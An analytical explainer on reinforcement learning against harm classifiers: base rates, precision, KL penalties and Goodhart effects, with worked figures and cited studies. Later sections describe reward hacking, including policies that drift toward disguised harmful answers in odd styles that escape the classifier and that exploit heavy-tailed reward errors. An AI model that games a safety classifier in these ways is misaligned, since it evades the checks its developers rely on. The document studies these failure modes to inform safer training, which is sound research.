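# What reinforcement learning learns when most harm flags are false alarms

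## When are most of a harm classifier's flags wrong?

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and each training step makes high-reward outputs more likely. To discourage harmful text, a developer can lower the reward whenever a second model, a harm classifier, labels the output harmful. Harm classifiers include toxicity classifiers, the guard models that companies publish for screening chatbots, and general language models that engineers prompt to label text as safe or harmful.

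The share of a classifier's flags that are wrong depends as much on how common harm is in the text it screens as on how accurate the classifier is. If harmful outputs are rare, even a small error rate on the many harmless ones can produce more false flags than correct ones. Most of the penalty then falls on harmless outputs. A model trained this way might learn to avoid harm, but it might also learn to avoid the topics, styles and lengths that trigger the classifier. The risk of this depends partly on the share of flags that are wrong, which can be calculated from a few measured rates.

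### From a score to a flag to a reward

Most harm classifiers compute a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, answers "safe" or "unsafe" in its first token (a token is a word or piece of a word). *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for Taiwan, uses the probability of that first token as the score. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gets scores from general language models in a similar way. It prompts for a verdict, takes the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token, and rescales them to sum to one. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish guard model that gives separate scores for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and by default flags the text if any score is above 0.5. The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen team,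 2025) labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator sets the threshold by deciding whether "controversial" counts as a flag.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Two versions of the smaller model from Wróbel and colleagues isolate this effect because they differ only in a corrected threshold for crime. On real user prompts, the correction cut the share of harmless text flagged from 1.20% to 0.63%. On a test set made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts, it also cut the share of harmful text caught from 70.2% to 55.7%.

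The simplest way to turn a flag into a reward is

reward = helpfulness score − λ × flag,

where the flag is 1 or 0 and λ is the size of the penalty. (A developer can also subtract the raw score and skip the threshold.) This is ordinary practice: the Qwen team used its guard model as a feedback signal in reinforcement learning and reports a safer model that stayed about as helpful.

The model in training is called the policy, π. For a prompt x it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y. A policy-gradient update samples some outputs, compares each reward R with a baseline b, roughly the reward one would expect for that prompt, and moves the model's parameters in the direction

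(R − b) × ∇ log π(y|x).

Outputs that score above the baseline become more probable, and the others become less probable. The update uses no information about which part of the text triggered a flag or whether the flag was right. Because all outputs share the same parameters, making one output less probable also makes similar outputs less probable, so a false alarm on one answer about medication doses could affect other answers about medication doses.

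Left alone, the process can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The reference policy π_ref is a fixed copy of the starting model, and a larger β holds the policy closer to it. What the harm penalty can do against this pull depends on the ratio k = λ/β, the penalty strength.

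Group normalization is one way to set the baseline. The algorithm samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A flag therefore counts only relative to the other outputs sampled for that prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses this method.

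### "False positive" means opposite things in two literatures

People who build harm classifiers treat "harmful" as the positive class, so a false positive is a harmless output that the classifier flags. In training, a false positive reduces the reward for a good output.

A second body of work studies verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. There "correct" is the positive class, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts and rewards. A harm classifier's false positive corresponds to the checker's false negative, a correct answer that the checker rejects. Applying a theorem about "false positives" from one literature to the other without swapping the terms therefore reverses the result.

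Here, a *false alarm* is a harmless output that the classifier flags, and a *missed harm* is a harmful output that it passes. The detection rate s, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. The false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the classifier flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, but a classifier can have a false-alarm rate of 1% while 99% of its flags are wrong.

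### The arithmetic of rare harm

Take N outputs, of which a share p, the harm rate, is truly harmful. The classifier flags a share s of those, which makes pNs correct flags. It also flags a share f of the harmless ones, which makes (1 − p)Nf false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful, and N cancels out of it:

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a policy writes 100,000 outputs with a harm rate of 0.1%, and the classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the 100 harmful outputs, the classifier flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 99,900 harmless outputs, it flags 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, so its precision is 8.3%. The same classifier's precision can be very different at other harm rates.

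| Harm rate | Harmful outputs | True flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Precision is 50% when ps equals (1 − p)f, which happens at a harm rate of f / (s + f), or 1.1% for this classifier. Below that rate, most flags are wrong. The threshold is roughly the false-alarm rate, with a correction for missed harm, so whether a false-alarm rate of 1% is low enough depends on p.

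Accuracy, the share of all outputs labeled correctly, is not a useful measure here. In the 0.1% row, the classifier labels 98,991 of 100,000 outputs correctly, fewer than the 99,900 that a program would get right by never flagging anything.

The flags are still informative. In that same row, a flag raises the probability that an output is harmful from 0.1% to 8.3%, and a harmful output is ninety times as likely to be penalized as a harmless one. Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is 0.89 in every row. The penalty distinguishes harmful outputs from harmless ones well, even though most of the total penalty falls on harmless text. Much of the disagreement about what such training teaches is about which of these two facts matters more.

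The table can also be read downward, as stages of one training run. If training works, the harm rate falls. True flags drop from 9,000 to 9 while false alarms rise from 900 to 1,000, so the penalty, which at first fell mostly on harm, ends up falling almost entirely on false alarms, even though the classifier hasn't changed. This assumes that s and f stay constant, which they probably won't. Training removes the harm that the classifier detects before the harm it misses, so s should fall for the remaining harm, lowering precision further. The false-alarm rate may fall too, but only if the policy has begun to avoid the things that cause false alarms.

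Many policies already start at the low harm rates in the table. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 313 openly harmful requests, without trying to trick them. When each model gave its single most straightforward answer, all but one of the models answered harmfully on no more than about 1.6% of the requests. At that harm rate, the example classifier would have a precision of 59%, even though the requests were chosen to elicit harm. Harmful answers still appeared with repeated sampling. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% to 74%. The Qwen team also found that safety-trained models rarely wrote anything unsafe, so it used models without such training to get unsafe examples for its classifier.

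### What classifiers achieve

A detection rate of 90% at a false-alarm rate of 1% is an optimistic assumption for most published classifiers. Chegini and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, to classify text as safe or unsafe. They tested it on nine public safety test sets, with the threshold set to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1%. The detection rate averaged 40.0% when the model answered at once and 13.8% when it first wrote out its reasoning. With the false-alarm limit at 0.1%, these averages fell to 19.8% and 3.7%.

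The damage from reasoning is surprising, since reasoning raised overall accuracy from 77% to 81%. Chegini and colleagues trace it to the scores. Without reasoning, doubtful cases get middling scores, so a stricter threshold can exclude them. With reasoning, nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, including those of harmless texts that reasoning led the model to call unsafe, so a stricter threshold cannot separate these texts from harmful ones. The pattern also held for models without special safety training, including the reasoning model QwQ-32B (31.7% without reasoning and 8.1% with it).

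The nine test sets contain either user prompts or model responses, and a reward has to score responses. On four of the five response sets, the version without reasoning caught between 13% and 31% of harmful responses at the 1% limit. On the fifth, which was much easier, it caught 78%.

Applied to the 100,000-output example, the averages give 40 true flags and 999 false alarms at s = 40% and f = 1%, a precision of 3.9%. With reasoning, the precision is 1.4%. At the default threshold, which applies when someone simply asks the model for a verdict, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of harmful text with a false-alarm rate of 15.3%. In the example, that gives 77 true flags and about 15,300 false alarms, a precision of 0.5%.

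That last figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary text, because several of these test sets include harmless items that their makers wrote or picked to look dangerous, which raises their false-alarm rates. Measurements on real traffic are scarcer. Wróbel and colleagues took one using 3,000 randomly chosen prompts that Polish users had sent to language models. They ran several guard models at default settings, and human annotators checked every prompt that any model flagged, judging each model by its own definition of unsafe.

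| Guard model | Prompts flagged | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B (v1.1) | 2.8% | 0.63% | 77.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 6.9% | 4.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.8% | 9.3% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 19.4% | 17.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 17.9% | 16.5% | 7.8% |

Most flags were wrong for four of the five models. The top-ranked model comes from the team that ran the comparison and was built for Polish, with a narrower list of harms, which is reason for some caution about the ranking. The detection rates are unknown because nobody checked the prompts that all five models left unflagged.

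A bigger limitation here is that these classifiers screened user input, and users ask for harmful things more often than safety-trained models supply them. Bielik Guard correctly flagged about 2.2% of prompts (its precision multiplied by the share it flagged), so at least that many were harmful by its definition. If the same model screened outputs with a harm rate of 0.1% and kept its false-alarm rate of 0.63%, its precision could not exceed 14%, even if it caught every harmful output. The best figure in the table is therefore due in good part to the harm rate of the text.

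Some classifiers perform about as well on test data as the one in the worked example. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. On 1,410 English messages, it caught 88.6% of harmful cases and flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. The 88.6% may be optimistic, because all the messages were synthetic and detection fell to 68% on a small set written by a language model that wrote none of the others. Even if both rates are accurate, only about 6% of the service's flags would be correct if 0.1% of messages were harmful.

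### Why test-set scores hide the problem

Guard-model papers mostly report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Precision depends on how common harm is, and test sets contain a lot of it because their builders would otherwise have to label a thousand harmless texts for every harmful one. The reported F1 therefore applies to settings where harm is common.

On a test set that is half harmful, the example classifier has a precision of 98.9% and an F1 of 0.94. On outputs with a harm rate of 0.1%, its F1 falls to 0.15. A second classifier also catches 90% of harm but flags 10% of harmless text. On the balanced test set it has an F1 of 0.90, a four-point gap that a reader might well dismiss. At a harm rate of 0.1%, its precision is 0.9%, compared with 8.3% for the first classifier, and it produces ten times as many false alarms.

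Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B is a real example. Its technical report gives it an average F1 of 88.1 (out of 100) over seven English prompt benchmarks, but its precision on the Polish prompts was 11.4%. Some of that drop must come from the change of language. The F1 average alone does not show the risk of such low precision.

A test set can be so lopsided that scores on it are nearly meaningless. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, evaluated Polish classifiers on a public set in which 97% of the prompts concern crime. They point out that a program that labels every input only as crime scores 0.910 on F1 pooled across all categories. When they tuned thresholds on that set, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. Refitting the thresholds on data with enough safe text fixed this, but the classifier then caught less of the harm in the original set.

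The harm rate of the training data also affects what a classifier flags. The Qwen team found that raising the ratio of safe to harmful examples from 1:1 to 2:1 made its classifier pass borderline texts it had previously flagged. Many guard models are trained on roughly balanced data (the Bielik Guard set is 55% safe, by design), so a default threshold of 0.5 suits text that is about half harmful, but any policy worth training produces harmful text less often than that.

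### How rare harm is in ordinary use

Outsiders had to guess at p for a long time, but the best published figures now come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and had another model grade the final reply in each. The table shows their rate for each category for GPT-5.4, and the precision the example classifier (s = 90%, f = 1%) would have if it looked for only that category.

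| Category | Per 100,000 replies | Precision of the example classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 9.0% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 5.4% |
| Hate | 39.0 | 3.4% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 1.4% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.4% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 0.3% |

The most common category has a rate of almost exactly 0.1%, as in the worked example. The rates for these six categories and three others that Williams and colleagues report add up to 274 per 100,000. One reply can fall into several categories, so the combined rate is at most 0.27%, which would limit an all-purpose classifier's precision to about 20%.

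Those rates come from graders that are also harm classifiers, so the same arithmetic applies to them. The real rate of self-harm content could be well below 3.7 per 100,000 if many flags were false alarms, or above it if the grader missed much. Williams and colleagues say that they validated the graders but that they may be imperfect.

A grader that flags only 3.7 replies in 100,000 cannot have a false-alarm rate above about 0.004% on that traffic, hundreds of times lower than the 1% in the worked example. So a strong model asked a narrow question can raise far fewer false alarms on everyday text than the results of Chegini and colleagues on deliberately hard test sets would suggest. It is still unknown whether most of its few flags are right, because that depends on f relative to p, and both are tiny here.

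The harm rate also depends heavily on which prompts a developer trains on. OpenAI keeps a collection of real prompts that previously drew bad replies from its models. GPT-5.4's replies to these prompts broke the harassment rules 21% of the time, compared with 0.06% in ordinary use. The example classifier's precision would be 96% on the hard prompts and 5% in ordinary use. If a developer mixes hard and everyday prompts in a single run, most of the correct flags come from the hard prompts, while the everyday ones keep producing false alarms.

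Researchers without access to private conversations can roughly estimate harm rates. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The rates of undesired behavior spanned four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about eleven of the rate in production. That is accurate enough to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.001%. The method can't estimate rates below about one message in 200,000, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

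Figures from other companies are less detailed and measure different things. *Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and finds severe "disempowerment potential", a risk that the exchange distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions, in fewer than one in a thousand. Anthropic gives a range of roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, depending on the subject. This is a rate of risky conversations and not of harmful outputs, though it is similarly low.

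### Random and systematic error

Precision measures the share of flags that are correct, regardless of which cases are wrongly flagged. For training, it also matters whether the false alarms are random or systematic.

An error is random if it is drawn afresh each time the classifier runs and its probability depends only on whether the output is truly harmful. If all false alarms were random, every harmless output would have the same small risk of being flagged, whatever its topic. In an approximate example, Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 messages through the same version of the commercial screening service three times, and 74 of them (3.2%) got a different decision in at least one run. Since the messages hadn't changed, something in the service varied between runs. Even this variation may not be strictly random, because messages close to the threshold presumably flip more often than others.

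A systematic error depends on features of the prompt or the output and recurs whenever those features appear. In the same test, some of the harmless messages were near-copies of harmful ones. They kept the sender, the opening and most of the wording but dropped the request for money, the pressure or the secrecy that made the original harmful. The service flagged 10 of these 171 near-copies, but none of the 133 educational texts about scams and abuse, the 126 accounts of past incidents or the 99 unrelated everyday messages. An average false-alarm rate of around 1% can therefore combine a rate near 6% on one kind of text with rates near zero on others. A policy can learn to avoid the kind of text that draws false alarms, which it could not do if they occurred at random.

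## What does a KL penalty do about false alarms?

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from false alarms. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula, so we can derive the effect of a given pattern of false alarms mathematically.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't specifically protect harmless outputs. False alarms that recur on the same outputs suppress them exactly as true flags would, while those that hit harmless outputs at random cancel out of the formula. How much harmless text is lost depends on the penalty strength k and on which differences between outputs the policy can act on.

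### The formula for the best policy

The policy that maximizes average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each output's new probability is its reference probability times the exponential of its reward over β, divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all outputs for the prompt x, so the new probabilities add up to one.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this with little more than algebra. The definition of π* can be rearranged as log(π/π_ref) = log(π/π*) + R/β − log Z. Averaging both sides over the policy's outputs and substituting into the objective gives

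average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Physicists know the formula for π* as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

If the reward is a helpfulness score minus λ × flag, the exponential splits into a helpfulness factor and a factor exp(−k × flag), where k = λ/β. We can include the helpfulness factor in the reference policy and study the flag's effect separately. The rates p, s and f then describe the policy that helpfulness training alone would have produced.

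The formula also renormalizes each prompt separately, so a false alarm changes the policy only when some other output to the same prompt isn't flagged. Suppose the classifier flags every real answer to a harmless medical question but no refusals, and the reference policy refuses 2% of the time. At k = 3, the best policy refuses 29% of the time, before counting any reward for helpfulness, which would lower that figure. If the classifier flagged the refusals too, the penalty would shrink every output's probability by the same factor, and after renormalization the refusal rate would still be 2%.

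Real training only approximates this optimum, because it stops after a limited number of steps and usually estimates the KL term from samples and clips extreme values. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), clipping reduces noise but also changes the objective, which more data does not fix.

### When each output's flag is fixed

Suppose the classifier is deterministic, so it either always flags a given output or never does. The relative probability of every flagged output is then multiplied by exp(−k), which is 0.05 at k = 3. The table applies this to the earlier example of 100,000 outputs (a harm rate of 0.1%, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%), assuming the same rates on every prompt. The figures are calculated from these assumptions and are not experimental results.

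| Kind of output | Reference policy | Best policy at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 90 | 4.5 |
| Harmful, missed | 10 | 10.1 |
| Harmless, flagged | 999 | 50.3 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 98,901 | 99,935 |

The penalty lowers the harm rate from 0.1% to about 0.015%, but 92% of the probability it suppresses belonged to harmless outputs. Precision among the flags stays at 8.3% because the penalty reduces true flags and false alarms by the same factor.

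These changes produce a KL divergence of about 0.009 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural ones). Even an infinitely strong penalty on flagged outputs, which would remove them all, would raise it to only 0.011 nats. Removing rare outputs adds little KL divergence. A harmless topic that makes up 0.1% of outputs could disappear altogether and add only 0.001 nats, so a low KL reading during training is no evidence that the policy has left rare harmless topics alone. The policy can remove rare harm for the same reason.

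*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) offers another way to judge the size of k. It treats the reference policy as a prior and exp(reward/β) as evidence that updates it. Suppose a developer wants the reference policy's outputs without the harmful ones, but has only the flags to identify them. A natural target multiplies each output's probability by the chance that the output is harmless, which is 91.7% for a flagged output and 99.99% for any other. Setting k to about 0.09 does this. Setting k to 3 would match the target if 95% of flagged outputs were harmful, but only 8.3% are. A developer could still have good reason to choose k = 3, since a harmful output may do far more damage than the loss of a harmless one.

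Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on precision. A penalty on fixed flags moves probability from flagged outputs to unflagged ones, so it improves the policy whenever the flagged outputs are worse on average. If false alarms were worth no more than the outputs that replace them, any classifier with a positive Youden's J would meet this condition. But they can be worth more, as when a refusal replaces a correct answer about medication doses. With eleven false alarms for every true flag, the penalty does net damage once the average loss per false alarm exceeds about one-eleventh of the harm from a harmful output. At a harm rate of 10%, where the same classifier raises ten true flags for each false alarm, the loss would have to exceed about ten times that harm.

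Changing k alters the size of this gain or loss but not its sign. With a graded score, the direction can change. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under its assumptions, as a policy relies more heavily on an imperfect score that ranks every output, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so it can improve at first and then decline. A raw harm score, unlike a single flag, has middling values, so it could produce such a change if its highest scores belonged mostly to real harm and its middling ones to valuable harmless text.

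Tuning β cannot selectively protect outputs that were flagged by mistake. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a related result for verifiable rewards in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Their checker never rejects a correct answer but sometimes accepts a wrong one, like a harm classifier that misses some harm but raises no false alarms. No method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers, because the record would be identical if the true labels of some accepted answers were swapped. This limit also applies to regularization, which uses only the policy and the checker's verdicts. The same argument applies to false alarms. If a true flag and a false alarm were swapped, training would proceed exactly as before, so no setting of the KL penalty could protect the harmless output in both cases.

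### When the errors are random

Now suppose that all the classifier's errors are random, so the chance of a flag depends only on whether the output is harmful. Let h be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The expected penalty is

λ × (f + (s − f)h).

Every output's flag penalty includes the constant λf, which renormalization removes. Only harmful outputs have an additional penalty, which multiplies their probability relative to harmless outputs by exp(−k(s − f)). At k = 3 this factor is 0.069, and the harm rate falls to about 0.007%. Harmless outputs keep their relative proportions, even though 92% of the flags on the reference policy's outputs are false alarms.

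When the errors are random, the harm rate ends up lower than with fixed flags, because every harmful output is flagged nine times out of ten and is therefore penalized on average. Fixed flags always miss the same 10 harmful outputs, so the harm rate can't fall below about 0.01% at any k.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) finds the same cancellation for verifiable rewards. The expected noisy reward equals a constant plus the true reward multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which is Youden's J. Random errors therefore act like a weaker penalty. Here the effective strength is 0.89 × 3, or 2.67. A perfect classifier at k = 3 would have reduced the harm rate to 0.005%, and the noisy classifier would reach the same rate if λ were raised by 12%.

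With a KL penalty, the weaker signal lowers the final success rate if nobody compensates for it. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, as long as J is positive, GRPO with a KL penalty and random errors settles at a success rate above the reference policy's but below what clean rewards would give. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect verifiers, reports that random errors mostly delay learning but also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed and a KL penalty applies.

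A result in *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) lets us compare the two kinds of error on one scale. For weak penalties, the KL divergence between the policy the true reward would produce and the policy actually learned is about half the variance of the reward error, divided by β². A constant error has no variance, so it does not change the policy. In the example, the variance of the error is about 0.01 × λ² with fixed flags, nearly all of it from false alarms. With random errors, the variance that remains after averaging over the classifier's draws is about 800 times smaller, even though the two classifiers have the same detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision.

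### When the policy generalizes

Both calculations assume the policy can set the probability of every output separately, or at least of every harmful one. A neural network can't do this freely, because the probabilities of similar outputs move together. It is more realistic to ask how training shifts general features of the text, such as harmfulness, style, topic or length.

Let φ be a number that describes some feature of an output, for example 1 if it uses a certain style and 0 if it doesn't. As the penalty strength increases, the average of φ under the best policy changes at the rate

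−Cov(φ, flag),

where the covariance is taken over the current policy's outputs. A feature becomes rarer if flagged outputs have more of it than average, and the formula makes no reference to why they do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for any behavior and any reward. They use it to explain why models trained on human preferences can become more likely to agree with users' false beliefs: agreement increases when it is overrepresented among high-reward answers.

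For a harm classifier, the covariance splits into a part from true flags and a part from false alarms:

Cov(φ, flag) = ps × (φ_true − φ_avg) + (1 − p)f × (φ_false − φ_avg).

Here φ_true, φ_false and φ_avg are the averages of φ among true flags, false alarms and all outputs. Each part is a group's share of all outputs multiplied by the difference between that group's average and φ_avg. In the example, true flags are 0.09% of outputs and false alarms are 1%, so the false alarms have eleven times the weight.

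That weight hardly matters for harm, because false alarms are harmless by definition, like almost everything else the policy writes. The covariance between harm and flags is p(1 − p)(s − f), and the harm rate initially falls by 89% of its value per unit of k. This holds for both fixed and random errors, and it is the strongest reason to doubt that low precision must ruin the training signal.

The weight matters a great deal for a feature that is common among false alarms. Suppose that 20% of outputs use a certain style, that harm is equally common with and without it, and that every false alarm falls on an output in this style. The true flags then contribute nothing to the covariance, and the false alarms contribute 1% × 0.8. The style's share of outputs therefore initially falls by 0.8 percentage points per unit of k, nine times as fast as the harm rate. Relative to its starting value, however,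 the style's share falls by only 4% per unit of k, much more slowly than the harm rate does.

The result depends on what the policy can adjust. If it can change only the share of a group of outputs as a whole, its best option is to multiply that share by exp(−k × the group's flag rate). The table shows the results for four kinds of policy, all with fixed flags.

| What the policy can adjust | Harm rate, k = 3 | Style share, k = 3 | Harm rate, k = 30 | Style share, k = 30 |
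|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output separately | 0.015% | 19.2% | 0.010% | 19.2% |
| Only harm | 0.007% | 20.0% | almost 0 | 20.0% |
| Only style | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Harm and style | 0.007% | 17.7% | almost 0 | 5.3% |

A policy that can adjust only how often its outputs are harmful does as well with fixed classifier errors as it would with random ones. It cannot single out the false alarms or the missed harms, so harmful and harmless outputs each get the average penalty for their group. Generalization can therefore help, because a policy that learns to avoid harm also suppresses harmful outputs that the classifier would have missed.

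The policy that can adjust only style is the worrying case. At k = 30, it has cut its use of a harmless style by about three-quarters but is exactly as harmful as before. Its metrics would still look good, because the share of outputs flagged has dropped by two-thirds and the precision of the remaining flags has risen from 8.3% to 25%.

A capable language model can presumably distinguish both harm and style, which would put it nearer the last row. In that row, a moderate penalty removes 93% of the harm and barely changes the style. Once the detectable harm is nearly gone, a stronger penalty mostly distorts the style. Raising k from 3 to 30 removes the last 0.007 percentage points of harm and a further 12 percentage points of the style. A model may also change its style first, since the initial covariance for style is nine times as large, but that depends on how training proceeds, which the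 formula for the optimum doesn't describe.

### Rare errors with extreme rewards

So far the reward has had only two levels. With other rewards, a few outputs might receive enormous scores by mistake, and a KL penalty can fail completely against such errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as true utility plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and otherwise light-tailed. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can reach any average reward, however high, while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy below any positive limit, however small.

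The proof works by shifting a little probability to very high rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 adds about the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the extreme rewards come from errors, true utility need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

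Harm flags can't cause this problem because the harm penalty lies between 0 and λ, so no output can get a higher reward than an ordinary unflagged one. Avoiding every flag in the example would raise the average reward by only about 0.011λ. Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as a way to prevent the problem. The policy may still abandon a harmless style to avoid flags.

A raw score may not have this protection. A probability of harm is bounded, but some developers might instead use the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "unsafe" to the probability of "safe", which has no limit. Lowering the probability of harm from 99% to 1% then earns about the same reward as lowering it from 1% to 0.0001%, although the second change is of little use. Adding an unbounded helpfulness score to a bounded harm penalty would also remove the protection.

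It is unclear how often extreme errors occur in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score general answer quality, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.02. Neither model was a harm classifier, though, and a stronger search might have found more extreme errors.

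A theorem shows that weakening the KL penalty lets true utility grow without bound if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. These conditions do not hold for harm classification. Utility has an upper limit if it depends only on whether an output is harmful. A harm classifier's errors also cannot be independent of the truth, because they can only make the penalty too large for a harmless output and too small for a harmful one.

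Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice and show that weaker assumptions may not be enough. In one example, the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only among mediocre outputs. The highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores returns average quality to its starting level. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, with mixed results. When goal and error are jointly normal, raising the measure still raises the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error. In a heavy-tailed example where large errors go with low values of the goal, raising the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

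### Why a low average error is not enough

Even without extreme tails, an error can be too rare to show up in a classifier's test results and still be common after training. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this error-regret mismatch: the reward model has a low average error on its training data, but the policy optimized against it does badly by the true reward. (Regret is the gap between a policy's true reward and the best achievable.)

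Fluri and colleagues show that if the training data gives every possible output some probability, a small enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But the error has to be small relative to the probability of the rarest output, which for language is tiny. For any fixed error tolerance, a reward model can stay within it and still produce a bad policy that favors outputs the data rarely covers. They extend this result to training with a KL penalty. If every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, a reward model can be accurate on the reference policy's outputs and still produce a bad policy. In their example, a chatbot answers dangerous questions with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers are so rare in the training data that a reward model could score them highly with almost no effect on its average error.

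This worst-case result shows that a harmful reward model consistent with the data exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. A simple flag also limits the damage, because the penalty can change the relative probability of two outputs by a factor of at most exp(k), or about 20 at k = 3. In the 100,000-output example, missed harms grow by only 1%. The danger is greater on prompts where nearly every output is flagged. If the reference policy answers a dangerous request in plain language 98% of the time and in an odd style that escapes the classifier 2% of the time, the odd style rises to 29% at k = 3. The calculation is the same as for refusals to the medical question. Unflagged outputs, whether refusals or disguised harmful answers, gain the probability that flagged outputs on the same prompt lose.

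Rewards that favor bad outputs are more dangerous. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyze a judge that is right about common outputs but gives a bonus to a few rare bad ones. Bad outputs make up only 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs, so the judge's average error is tiny. But the policy that maximizes this judge's reward under a KL penalty produces bad outputs 2% of the time if the bonus is 3 times β, and 52% of the time if it is 7 times β. They also prove that regret is at most the variance of the reward error on a labeled sample, times a coverage factor, divided by 2β. The coverage factor measures how much more probable an output can become under the optimized policies than it was in the labeled sample. A harm classifier validated only on the reference policy's outputs could therefore have a small error variance but a very large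 coverage factor.

Rare harm also weakens guarantees that depend on correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a reward that correlates with the true goal under a base policy, but doing worse on the true goal as a result. The paper proves that staying close enough to the base policy prevents this, and that a weaker correlation requires more regularization. For the example classifier, the correlation between flag and harm is 0.89 at a harm rate of 10%, 0.27 at 0.1% and 0.09 at 0.01%, with the same detection and false-alarm rates in all three cases. So as training lowers the harm rate, more regularization is needed under the theory, but the KL penalty's weight usually stays fixed.

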